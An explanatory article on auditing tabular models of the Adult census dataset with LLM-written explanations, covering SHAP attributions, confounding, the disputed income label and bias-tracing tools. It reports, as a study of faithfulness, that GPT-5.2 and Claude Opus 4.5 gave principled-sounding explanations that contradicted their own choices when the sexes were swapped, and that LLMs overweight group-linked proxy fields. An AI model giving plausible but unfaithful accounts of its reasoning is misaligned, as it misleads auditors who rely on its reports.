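# Auditing Tabular Datasets and Models with Explanations Written by Language Models

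## Predictions from tables and explanations in words

Banks, hospitals and government agencies keep much of their data about people in tables, and machine-learning models trained on those tables help decide who gets a loan or a follow-up appointment. Such a model may make accurate predictions for bad reasons. Researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to put those reasons into words so that an auditor can inspect them. An auditor here is anyone who checks whether a model or its data are fit for use.

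A model that estimates incomes from census records might predict that a man earns more than $50,000 a year, with the explanation "because he is married". This could mean that the model relies on marital status and would have given a different answer if he were single, that married men in the records tend to earn more, whether or not the model uses that fact, or that marriage raised his income. Each claim needs different evidence. A counterfactual test, which changes the man's record and runs the model again, gives evidence about what the model uses. Counting rows shows whether married men in the records tend to earn more. Neither method shows that marriage raises anyone's income. The explanation may also reflect only what people usually write about income, which an LLM has absorbed from its training text.

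### The table and the label

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a feature, except the label column, which the model has to predict. A classifier is a model that picks a label from a fixed set. It learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels in the training rows. Its developers then measure how often it is right on rows they held back. This procedure does not distinguish features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it.

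The usual example is *Adult* (1996), a dataset in the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It has 48,842 rows and 14 features, and its label records whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Barry Becker, then at Silicon Graphics, extracted it from 1994 US census data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that interviewers questioned people in March 1994, at home or by telephone, for the Current Population Survey. Becker kept respondents aged 17 or over who worked at least an hour a week and had an income above $100. Two thirds of them are men, and about 7% of the rows are missing at least one value.

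Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the dataset by 2021. They also found that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and that the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. What the label measures is disputed. Only 23.9% of the rows are above the threshold, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 76.1% of the time. A standard logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 85%.

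Five columns matter most for what follows. Marital status has seven values, including "married with a civilian spouse", "divorced" and "never married". Relationship gives a person's place in the household, such as husband, wife or own child. Education has sixteen levels, from preschool to doctorate, and another column repeats them as numbers. Occupation has fourteen broad categories, and sex has two values. These columns overlap. For example, "husband" implies both marital status and sex. A developer might delete the sex column because sex is a protected attribute, on which the law restricts decisions, but the relationship column would still be a proxy for it. The table has no column for a spouse's income, and nothing links rows that describe members of the same household, so a model can learn that a man has a wife but nothing else about her.

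### Log-odds and additive models

A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to add effects to. Many classifiers therefore do their adding on another scale, the log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability that the person earns over $50,000. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and Adult's base rate of 23.9% has log-odds of about −1.16. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting point: it lifts a person from 50% to 73%, and another from 95% only to 98%. An effect that looks large on this scale may hardly matter for a case that is already nearly certain.

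An additive model makes the sum explicit. It has one curve per feature, and the score is the total of the heights at which the person's values meet the curves:

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

Here β₀ is a constant and *M* is the number of features. For a feature with categories, the "curve" is a list of numbers. Suppose the list for marital status has +1.0 for "married" and −0.9 for "never married" (the figures are invented). Changing a person's entry from "married" to "never married" then lowers their log-odds by 1.9, whatever their age or job. The auditor can read this off the model without an explanation in words. But a husband can't be never married, so a realistic change to his row would also alter the relationship column, which has its own list of numbers.

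Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, count additive models among the inherently interpretable ones. The most popular classifiers for tables are harder to interpret. XGBoost, for instance, builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, a paper on training LLMs to reason over tables, compared XGBoost with six open-weight LLMs that answered without training examples. On Adult, XGBoost had an F1 score of 72.0 out of 100, and the LLMs scored between 51.3 and 61.9. F1 balances the share of high earners a model finds against the share of its "yes" answers that are right. These results are a good reason to use the trees for prediction and an LLM only for explanation. But such an ensemble typically has thousands of trees, and a reader would learn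 practically nothing from tracing one person's record through all of them.

### Feature attribution

What an auditor can get from such a model is a feature attribution, a number for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. The most used kind, SHAP values, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who took the arithmetic from Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on dividing a joint gain among players. Start from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the person. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in the expected output when it appears. The credit can depend on the order, so average it over all possible orders. In symbols, the attribution of feature *i* is

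$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every subset that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Two features are enough to see it work. Let the model use only marital status and education, and let its expected log-odds for our man, again with invented numbers, be as follows:

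| What is known | Expected log-odds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.2 |
| Marital status only | −0.2 |
| Education only | −0.4 |
| Both | +1.0 |

If marital status comes first, it adds −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0. If it comes after education, it adds 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4. With two features, each order has weight one half, so the attribution for marital status is (1.0 + 1.4)/2 = 1.2. Education adds 0.8 when it comes first and 1.2 when it comes second, so its attribution is 1.0. The baseline and the two attributions sum to −1.2 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 1.0, which is the model's output and corresponds to a probability of 73%.

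Lundberg and Lee required an explanation to have three properties. Its parts must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley's formula satisfies all three.

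An attribution is always relative to an average. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the mean. If half the people in a table were married and the weight on marriage were 2, every married person would get +1 and every unmarried person −1. The exact calculation requires a lot of computation, since it covers 8,192 subsets for each of Adult's 14 features. Software therefore approximates it, often by assuming that features are independent, which "husband" and "married" clearly are not. The 1.2 in the example is a contribution to the model's output, not an estimate of how marriage affects a man's pay.

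### Four kinds of explanation written by LLMs

An LLM can produce the explanation "because he is married" in several ways, and the important difference for an audit is what information the LLM had in its input.

For a row rationale, the LLM is given a row and its true label and explains the label, without any trained model's prediction. Liang and colleagues also gave it statistics for each feature among high and low earners, sixteen similar rows drawn from both groups, and a list of features ranked by their importance to a separate tree model. That ranking was the only information in the prompt that came from a trained model. They instructed the LLM to explain why the given label is plausible, and if the text ended in the other label, they discarded it and ran the row again. The LLM is therefore told that the man earns over $50,000 before it writes a reason. Its explanation "because he is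 married" may reflect a real pattern in the table, especially where it cites the statistics, but it cannot be a report of how any classifier reached a decision.

A self-explanation is an LLM's explanation of its own prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned rows of the Adult dataset into short descriptions. One describes a never-married white man aged 25 to 54 with a master's degree who does part-time clerical work for a state government. They asked 18 LLMs whether each person earned more than $50,000 and had each model explain its answer. The LLM has the description and, if it answers before explaining, its own answer, but no written record of the computation behind that answer. Researchers disagree about how far it can report on that computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, while Mayne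 and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour somewhat more than explanations from different models did.

For an attribution narrative, one model makes the prediction and an LLM writes the explanation. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual pipeline: a trained model makes a prediction, software computes the SHAP values and ranks them by size, and the top features go into a structured prompt from which an LLM writes a story. The LLM receives only a short list of numbers about the model, not the model itself. If marital status heads the list with +1.2, "because he is married" is a fair summary of the list, but a sentence about married men being more settled in their careers would be the LLM's own addition. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second LLM to extract the claims from a narrative and compares them with the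 SHAP table, but the table has no information for checking assumptions of that sort.

Finally, in an audit report, the LLM examines another model. It may read the model itself, for instance the curves of an additive model written out as numbers, or it may send the model cases and note the predictions. It then lists what the model does and where it goes wrong. An auditor can check a finding such as "The model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of anyone married" against the curve. This makes the audit report the most direct of the four, but it is still not safe, because an LLM can misread a curve it has been given. Singh and colleagues put hallucination, by which they mean incorrect or baseless explanations, first among the problems of using LLMs to interpret anything.

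### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. To make faithfulness testable, Mayne and colleagues assume that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. If "because he is married" is a faithful explanation, someone who has read it should be better at guessing the model's prediction for a similar man who is divorced.

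Their paper has an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. Most readers would accept that explanation. But when the sexes were swapped, so that going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, even though the same principle still favored going straight. One such pair is weak evidence, because an LLM may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

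A faithful explanation can also be hard to believe. In Adult, the column *fnlwgt* is a weight that census statisticians used to scale the sample up to the whole population. Suppose a classifier relied on it, and changing this number alone turned a "no" into a "yes". "Because his survey weight is 190,000" would then be a faithful explanation, but a reader who chose between explanations by how sensible they sounded would discard it and miss the fault.

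Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, since one only has to ask people. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced narratives written from SHAP values, reports that over 90% of the members of the public surveyed found them convincing. That is good news for anyone who has to communicate a model's decisions, but it does not show whether the narratives described the model accurately. Faithfulness does not apply to a row rationale, because there is no prediction for it to explain. An auditor can only check whether its claims are true of the data and of the world.

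## Marital status and education as reasons for income

"Because he is married" can mean that a model uses marital status to predict income, that married people in the data tend to earn more, or that marriage raises income. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, but people tend to accept them together because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Suppose a lender trains a model on 200 records from a single branch. By chance, high incomes are more common among the married customers in that sample, so the model learns to give married people higher scores. The lender's full table has no such pattern, and marriage has no effect on anyone's pay. The model still uses marital status, so "because he is married" is a faithful explanation of its predictions.

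Or suppose that marriage raises every man's pay by 5%, but the men who marry tend to have left school early and would have earned 5% less than other men if they had stayed single. Married and unmarried men then earn about the same on average. If the table has no column for schooling, marital status won't help a model trained on it predict income, and neither the data nor the model will show the effect of marriage.

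An auditor is more likely to meet a pattern in the data that no effect of marriage produced. That case needs a few numbers.

### A gap that age explains

In an invented example, 20 of 100 younger people are married, as are 80 of 100 older people. Whether married or not, 10% of the younger people and 40% of the older people have a high income.

| | Married, high income | Unmarried, high income |
|---|---|---|
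| Younger | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Older | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Everyone | 34 of 100 (34%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Married people in the table are more than twice as likely to have a high income, a gap of 18 percentage points, but marriage makes no difference within each age group. The gap arises because most of the married people are older, and older people earn more. Age is a confounder, a common cause of both marriage and income.

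The standard remedy is to compare like with like and then average. Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018), in *Bias in OLAP Queries*, built a system called HypDB that does this for database queries, using the formula

$$\text{effect of } T \text{ on } Y = \sum_{z} \bigl(E[Y \mid T=1, z] - E[Y \mid T=0, z]\bigr)\Pr(z)$$

where *T* is 1 for married people, *Y* is 1 for people with a high income, and *z* runs over the groups to compare within. With the two age groups, the sum is (0.10 − 0.10) × ½ + (0.40 − 0.40) × ½ = 0.

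The result is a causal effect only under two conditions. First, each group must contain both married and unmarried people, which anyone can check by counting. Second, within each group, whether people are married must be unrelated to what they would have earned married or single. The table cannot confirm this second condition because it does not record what a married man would have earned single. If healthier people both marry more and earn more, for example, the result still partly reflects health after adjusting for age.

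The weight a model gives marital status depends on which other columns it has. A logistic regression trained on these 200 people with marital status as its only feature would predict log-odds about 1.0 higher for married people than for unmarried people. If age group were added, the coefficient for being married would be exactly zero and the coefficient for being older would be about 1.8. Both models fit the table correctly. A developer who removed the age column, perhaps because the law restricts its use, would therefore get a model that uses marital status as a proxy for age.

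### The gap in Adult

In the 32,561 training rows of Adult, 44.7% of people married to a civilian spouse have the label "over $50,000", against 4.6% of the never married. Age must explain some of this gap. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, found that few people under 25 or over 60 are above the threshold, and people under 25 are mostly single. But age can't explain all of it. Divorced people are mostly well past their twenties, and only 10.4% of them are above the threshold, though more of them are women, which also lowers the figure.

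Salimi and colleagues used HypDB to study the income gap between men and women in the Adult dataset, where 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income. Several earlier papers had interpreted this gap as evidence of discrimination. HypDB searches a table for columns that could distort such a comparison, adjusts for them, and ranks them by how much of the distortion each accounts for. On Adult, the adjustment reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to about 2. Marital status had the highest responsibility score, at 0.58, followed by education at 0.13 and capital gains at 0.07.

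That result needs care because nothing in the table can cause a person's sex, so marital status is an odd confounder of sex and income. Sex and marital status could be related because marriage works out differently for men and women, or because of how someone selected the rows. Salimi and colleagues wrote that the dataset does not meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions. The detail behind the score was more useful. The table has many more married men than married women, and marriage is associated with high income, which led them to doubt the label itself.

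### Whose income the label records

They reported that the income column holds adjusted gross income from US tax returns, which depends on whether a couple files jointly or separately. The column therefore "could be household income", and they advised against using Adult to investigate sex discrimination. Three years later, *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which also has Babak Salimi as an author, stated without hedging that Adult reports household income for married people. If so, marriage is tied to the label by construction. A husband on $30,000 and a wife on $25,000 are each well below the threshold, but their combined income is above it.

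By contrast, the data sheet that Fabris and colleagues compiled for Adult describes the label as the respondent's own income and the attributes as self-reported. Ding and colleagues also refer to individual income.

Judging by the documentation, Salimi and colleagues are very likely right that the label comes from adjusted gross income. UCI describes the label only as a person's income, but the $100 minimum in its filter for the rows is written "AGI>100". A page for a sister dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), lists AGI as the code for adjusted gross income. It also says that the sister dataset's label came from "total person income" rather than adjusted gross income, and so might behave differently from Adult's. The documentation contains no more direct statement of the source.

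The meaning of the survey's adjusted gross income is less clear for a married person. *UH_AGI_A1*, an entry from IPUMS, an archive that distributes US census and survey data, covers the variable as the survey released it from 1992 to 2010. The variable applies to all persons, but its value comes from the head of the tax filing unit, and a couple who file jointly are one such unit. IPUMS's entry on the harmonized version instead describes an individual's taxable income before tax, minus items such as pension contributions and alimony. The same entry explains that interviewers did not ask for this number. The Census Bureau computed it with a model that simulates tax returns, drawing partly on statistics from the tax authority. So if the label is adjusted gross income, it was neither self-reported nor taken from an actual tax form.

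Adult's training portion has 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives. Fewer wives than husbands had paid work in 1994, but the ratio was far below eight to one. One explanation is that the survey put a couple's joint income on the row of the filing unit's head and nothing on the spouse's row. The condition "AGI>100" would then have removed most working wives. The remaining wives are also above the threshold slightly more often than the husbands, 47.5% against 44.9%, which would be surprising if the label recorded their own pay. Both facts fit a label based on the filing unit's income, but they don't prove it, because the few wives listed as heads may have been unusually high earners.

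The description "household income" is slightly wrong, since a grown son who lives with his parents and files his own return has his own figure. "The respondent's own income" is probably wrong for many married people. These sources don't show how many married people are above $50,000 only because of a spouse's money, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap is an artefact.

The question looks answerable. Ding and colleagues matched Adult against the original 1994 survey and found exact counterparts for 13 of its 15 columns, all but native country and the survey weight. The income label therefore has an exact counterpart, which a researcher could compare with each spouse's own income, couple by couple. Comparing Adult with its sister dataset is a poor substitute because the sister dataset includes children from birth, who would lower its share of high-income people under any definition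 of income. Le Quy and colleagues report one high-income person for every 3 others in Adult and one for every 15 in the sister dataset.

An auditor who needs a label for personal income can use ACSIncome, a replacement for Adult from Ding and colleagues. It keeps the $50,000 threshold and the columns for marital status and household relationship, but bases its label on each person's total income. The 2018 version covers about 1.66 million people. If marriage predicts the label much less well in ACSIncome than in Adult, joint tax returns might explain the difference, but so might nearly a quarter century of social change.

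The dispute also complicates the claim that marriage raises income. If the label adds up a couple's income, getting married can change a man's label from "no" to "yes" without changing what anyone earns. If an LLM explained such a row by saying that married men are more settled in their careers, the explanation would sound sensible, but the label would have changed only because two incomes were added together.

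### What economists have found

Education also predicts the label in Adult. The share of people above the threshold is 16.0% among those whose education stopped at a high-school diploma and 41.5% among those with a bachelor's degree. This gap is smaller than the one between married and never-married people, but the evidence that education raises income is far stronger than the evidence that marriage does.

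The association between schooling and income may not be entirely causal, because bright or well-connected children may stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway. Economists can't assign people to years of schooling at random, so they look for situations in which something close to chance affects how long people stay in school. *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?* (Angrist and Krueger, 1991) uses the quarter of the year in which people were born. American children born early in the year tended to start school at an older age, so they reached the legal leaving age with slightly less schooling. If quarter of birth has no other bearing on pay, then a pay difference between people born in different quarters must come from schooling. Quarter of birth is then an instrumental variable, meaning that it shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome in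 no other way. The estimated return to a year of school was close to the plain association between schooling and pay.

Birth quarter affects schooling so little that estimates based on it can be unreliable. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, showed that some versions of the analysis gave similar estimates even with randomly generated birth quarters. But other methods give similar results. Ashenfelter and Rouse (1998), in *Income, Schooling, and Ability*, compared identical twins with different amounts of schooling, who share their genes and most of their home background. They estimated that each extra year raised earnings by about 9%, and that simple comparisons between unrelated people overstated the return only slightly. David Card's review of this literature, *The Causal Effect of Education on Earnings* (1999), concluded that the average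 return is not much below what a simple regression suggests. Twins who choose different amounts of schooling may differ in other ways, so the twin studies have weaknesses too. But these weaknesses differ from those of the birth-quarter method, so the similar results are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Researchers have reached no such agreement about marriage. In ordinary regressions, married American men earn 10 to 20% more than comparable men who never married. Marriage might raise pay if husbands work harder or if their wives take over the housework. Alternatively, men who earn well, or soon will, might be more likely to marry.

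Some early studies that tried to separate these explanations suggested that marriage itself raises men's wages. Ginther and Zavodny (2001), in *Is the Male Marriage Premium Due to Selection?*, looked at shotgun weddings, where a pregnancy prompted the marriage and the groom's prospects presumably mattered less. These husbands had nearly the same premium as other husbands, which suggests that selection explains little of it. Antonovics and Town (2004), in *Are All the Good Men Married?*, compared identical male twins and estimated that marriage raised wages by as much as 27%.

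Later studies that followed the same men for years came to the opposite conclusion. *New Evidence Against a Causal Marriage Wage Premium* (Killewald and Lundberg, 2017) found that men's wages began to fall before divorce, and that men who married late had no unusual rise in pay around the wedding. Young men often marry at an age when their pay is rising quickly, so marriage can appear to cause the rise. *Is There a Male Marital Wage Premium?* (Ludwig and Brüderl, 2018) accounted for differences between men in both wage level and rate of wage growth, and the premium disappeared.

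The later work is more persuasive because it shows whether the rise in pay or the wedding came first, which a comparison of twins at one point in time can't show. The causal effect of marriage on men's pay therefore lies between zero and a moderate premium, with the recent evidence nearer to zero. Even the estimate of 27% would be far too small to explain most of a gap between 4.6% and 44.7%. Education should carry more weight than marriage as a causal explanation of income, although marriage is the stronger predictor in Adult.

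### Why coefficients are not a list of effects

A model that adjusts for everything at once does not replace this literature. A logistic regression on Adult has one or more coefficients for every column, and each describes how the log-odds change with that feature while the others stay fixed. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading every coefficient as its feature's effect. In a typical medical paper, the first table describes the participants and the second lists the coefficients of a regression. The researchers study one exposure and choose the other variables to isolate its effect, but readers treat every row of the second table as the same kind of effect.

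No single regression is right for estimating every effect, because the columns to include depend on which effect the analyst wants. Suppose a degree raises a person's pay by $10,000 a year, with $2,000 coming from higher pay within the same occupation and $8,000 from access to better-paid occupations. A regression that includes occupation holds it fixed, so the coefficient for the degree is $2,000. A reader who took this as the full benefit of a degree would underestimate it by a factor of five. Leaving occupation out gives $10,000, provided that nothing else confounds the comparison. But an analyst who wanted the effect of occupation would have to include education, because it influences both occupation and pay.

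Researchers call the $10,000 the total effect and the $2,000 the direct effect. The difference can matter for an audit. Salimi and colleagues used HypDB to examine online prices at the American office-supplies retailer Staples, after journalists reported that poorer customers were paying more. Income had no direct effect on price, but Staples set prices partly by how far a customer lived from a competitor's store, and people with low incomes tended to live farther away. A list of coefficients with income near zero would have been accurate but would not have shown why poorer customers paid more.

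Estimating the direct effect of education also requires that no unrecorded factor affects both occupation and income. If ambition, which is not in the data, leads people into well-paid occupations and to higher pay within them, then holding occupation fixed distorts the coefficient for education. A person with little education who still reached a professional job is probably more ambitious than a graduate in the same job, so comparing the two mixes the benefit of the degree with a difference in ambition.

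Adult's overlapping columns also make coefficients hard to interpret. The dataset records education both as a category and as a number, and a model can split the weight between the two columns in endless ways and make identical predictions. Similarly, the coefficient for "married" may be small only because the coefficient for "husband" accounts for the rest of the effect.

More flexible models have the same problems, and so do additive curves and SHAP values. An LLM that receives a list of coefficients or attributions and writes a "because" for each entry will commit the Table 2 fallacy for every feature, unless its instructions or training prevent it. The list may still describe the model accurately, and an auditor can check that separately with counterfactual tests.

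### Tracing bias to training rows

Coefficients and attributions also don't show which training data led to a model's behavior. Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher that searches for groups of training rows whose removal would make a model less biased. It describes each group in a short phrase, such as "divorced or separated women aged 45 or over".

The user first chooses a measure of bias. For Adult, this was the share of men whom the model predicts to have high incomes minus the share of women. Call it *F*. The responsibility of a group of rows *S* is the fraction of the bias that disappears when a developer deletes those rows and trains the model again:

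$$R(S) = \frac{F(\text{original model}) - F(\text{model trained without } S)}{F(\text{original model})}$$

If the gap was 20 percentage points and fell to 17.6, the responsibility would be 12%. Gopher divides this by the group's share of the training data, so a small group ranks above a large group with the same effect. It also skips groups that overlap too much with one it has already listed.

Training a new model for every possible group would take far too long. Gopher estimates the result with influence functions, which work out how a model's parameters would shift if one row were missing:

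$$\text{shift in parameters} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *n* is the number of training rows and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of row *z*'s error, which measures how strongly that row pulls on the parameters. *H* measures how sharply the total error curves around the current solution, and so how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. Gopher calculates the change in bias from the shift in parameters. Adding up the shifts for each row in a group ignores how similar rows reinforce each other, so Gopher uses a more elaborate formula for groups that includes some of these interactions. On a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, that formula came closest to the results of retraining. Influence functions were up to 10,000 times faster than retraining when the group was no more than a tenth of the data.

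The search starts with groups defined by one condition, such as "female", and combines them step by step. It drops any group below a minimum size (5% of the rows in the main experiments) and keeps a combined group only if its responsibility is higher than that of both groups it came from.

The calculation requires a model whose error changes smoothly with its parameters, such as logistic regression or a neural network. It can't be used with tree ensembles such as XGBoost. Pradhan and colleagues found that, on Adult, the estimates greatly understated the true effects even for neural networks.

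For a small neural network trained on Adult, one of the top three groups was divorced or separated women aged 45 or over. They made up 6.3% of the rows, and deleting them reduced the gap between men and women by 11%. Deleting everyone married, about 47% of the data, removed the gap almost completely, so a user who read only the top three would have missed the most important fact about the model. Pradhan and colleagues write that married people missed the list because their effect was small for the group's size, but the reported figures don't quite support that. The percentage reduction in the gap divided by the percentage of rows deleted is about 2.1 for married people (nearly 100 divided by 47) and about 1.7 for the divorced or separated women (11.0 divided by 6.3). However, the ranking relied on estimated effects, and a serious underestimate for so large a group would explain the omission.

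Gopher can also propose changing rows instead of deleting them. In one experiment it selected people aged 45 or over who were divorced, separated or widowed, 9.1% of the data. Deleting them reduced the bias by 13.3%, and rewriting them all as married reduced it by 13.8%. The rewriting works because it adds many people with low incomes to the married group, which weakens the link between marriage and the label and so reduces the advantage of the many married men. Rewriting was much less effective for never-married women. Deleting them reduced the bias by 19.1%, while the best rewriting that Gopher found reduced it by only 0.6%.

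Pradhan and colleagues call these explanations causal, which is true in the sense that deleting the rows and retraining changes the model. But the explanations describe how training rows affect a model's bias, not whether marriage affects pay. A group with high responsibility also need not contain any errors, since its rows may accurately record an unequal society. In Adult, the fault may lie in the label. If so, deleting the married rows discards almost half the data, and changing single people to married adds false entries to a column that was correct.

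## When a reason counts as unreasonable

Anyone who plans to delete the married rows or the marital-status column from Adult should first decide what is wrong with "because he is married" as a reason. People who call a reason unreasonable may mean any of four faults, and a check for one often misses the others.

### Four faults

A reason contradicts domain knowledge if it conflicts with something well established about the subject. For example, education raises pay, so an income model that lowered people's scores for having a degree would be using such a reason.

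A reason holds only in this dataset if the feature predicts the label in the existing rows but wouldn't in new cases. Suppose a lender numbers its customers in the order they joined, and the last 500 in its table joined during a recession and often defaulted. A model may learn that a high customer number predicts default. It would then keep rejecting new customers long after the recession, because their numbers are even higher. The customer number is a spurious reason because it neither causes default nor predicts it consistently over time.

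A reason is a proxy for a protected attribute if the feature it cites carries information about that attribute. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2020) describes a company that replaces its policy against hiring women who have young children with a policy against hiring anyone who has had a recent career break. A career-break column in a hiring table could have the same effect, even if the table has no columns for sex or children.

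Finally, a reason counts as unreasonable if a law or an organization's own policy forbids using it, however well it predicts. An American lender may correctly find that married applicants repay more reliably, but federal law still prohibits favoring them for being married.

One feature can have some of these faults and not others:

| Feature and use | Contradicts domain knowledge | Holds only in this dataset | Proxy for a protected attribute | Barred |
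|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number, for the lender above | No known reason for it to matter | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Marital status, for US loans | No | Probably not | It is itself protected | Yes |
| Career break, for hiring | No | Probably not | Yes, for women with young children | Depends on the law and the job |
| Fitness test, for hiring firefighters | No | No | Yes, for sex | Usually not |

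The firefighter example also comes from Criado and colleagues. Fitness results correlate with sex, but an employer may lawfully use them because the job requires strength.

Their paper turns such distinctions into an algorithm. It looks for protected attributes among a model's inputs, and for inputs that reveal a protected attribute. It also compares how often each group receives a given outcome, and reports a violation for group *p* and outcome *o* if

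$$\Pr(o \mid p) < x \cdot \max_{p'} \Pr(o \mid p')$$

where the maximum is the rate of the group that receives the outcome most often. The user chooses *x*. A US guideline on hiring sets it at four fifths. A model that reproduced the gap between women and men in Adult (11% against 30%) would have a ratio of 0.37 and fail easily. A model can also take sex as an input and pass the comparison of rates, if sex hardly affects its output. Criado and colleagues call that violation inconsequential, but they still report it as a possible sign of bad practice.

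To find inputs that reveal a protected attribute, Criado and colleagues use a single measure of how much two variables depend on each other, with a cut-off of 0.6. An average over a whole column can hide a single value that fully reveals the attribute. In Adult's relationship column, "husband" reveals a person's sex, while "own child" reveals almost nothing about it.

### Odd reasons that are sound

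A reason that looks odd to an auditor can still be correct. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied such reasons in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They trained simple classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews, using 200,000 reviews for each of five product categories. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicted a negative review because customers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't. "Problems" predicted a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems".

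Qu and colleagues distinguish these words from features that look odd because of an anomaly in the training data. They kept a word for the main part of their study only if removing it made a classifier significantly less accurate. They then asked people whether each word signalled a positive or negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The 50 participants who had only their intuition got the direction right half the time and both answers right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. An auditor who deleted every feature these people found unconvincing would have made the classifiers less accurate for no good reason.

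Some other participants saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They gave more correct answers but did not find the system noticeably more understandable or trustworthy. Seeing typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" for the word "minutes", helped people explain why a word was predictive. Combining the chart with phrases or sample reviews worked best. An auditor can do much the same with a table by counting the labels of the rows that contain an odd value and then reading some of those rows.

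Still, the test reviews came from the same website as the training reviews, so a feature can pass the test even if it is predictive only in this dataset. The lender's customer number would pass the same kind of test, because rows held back at random from the same table would also include recession customers. The lender would need records from a later year to find the problem.

An odd pattern can also be real but dangerous to act on. Qu and colleagues mention a well-known medical case in which a history of asthma predicted a lower risk of death among patients with pneumonia. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively. The pattern was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

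### Predictive reasons with the wrong weight

A reason that predicts well can still be unreasonable, as the ban on using marital status in lending shows. Even where the law permits a feature, a model can give it far more weight than its predictive value supports. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured this in LLMs that make the decisions themselves.

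Each prompt described two simulated patients, and the LLM chose which one should have priority. In the main version, each patient had twelve numeric fields, eight of which always contributed to the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values varied with a group label that never appeared in the prompt. Wu and Xiao controlled how much the proxies added to the risk, starting from zero. The prompt also listed eighty other patients with their risk scores, so the LLM could in principle work out which fields contributed to risk.

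To measure how far an LLM relied on the proxies, they took one patient in each pair, the target, and replaced that patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in either group. Everything else stayed the same. They also swapped the order of the two patients, since an LLM may favor whichever comes first. Reliance, in percentage points, is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i(1) - c_i(0)\bigr)$$

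where *n* is the number of pairs and *c*ᵢ(1) is the share of the two orders in which the LLM chose the target of pair *i* when the target had the proxy values of group 1. *c*ᵢ(0) is the same share with the values of group 0. If an LLM chose the target 60% of the time with one group's values and 40% of the time with the other's, its reliance would be 20 points. This is a counterfactual test, and by itself it shows only that the LLM uses the proxies.

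Whether 20 points is too much depends on what the proxies predict. Wu and Xiao therefore ran the same altered patients through two reference procedures. One knows the true rule and always picks the patient at higher risk, so its reliance is exactly zero when the proxies predict nothing. The other is a Bayesian linear regression, which has to learn the weights from the same eighty examples as the LLM. Its estimate of the weights is

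$$\hat\theta = \left(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where *X* holds the fields of the eighty examples, *y* their risk scores and *I* is the identity matrix. The noise in the scores, *σ*, is 0.5, and *τ*, the expected spread of the weights, is 1. The added term pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which makes the regression less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. Its reliance is an estimate of how much the evidence in the prompt warrants.

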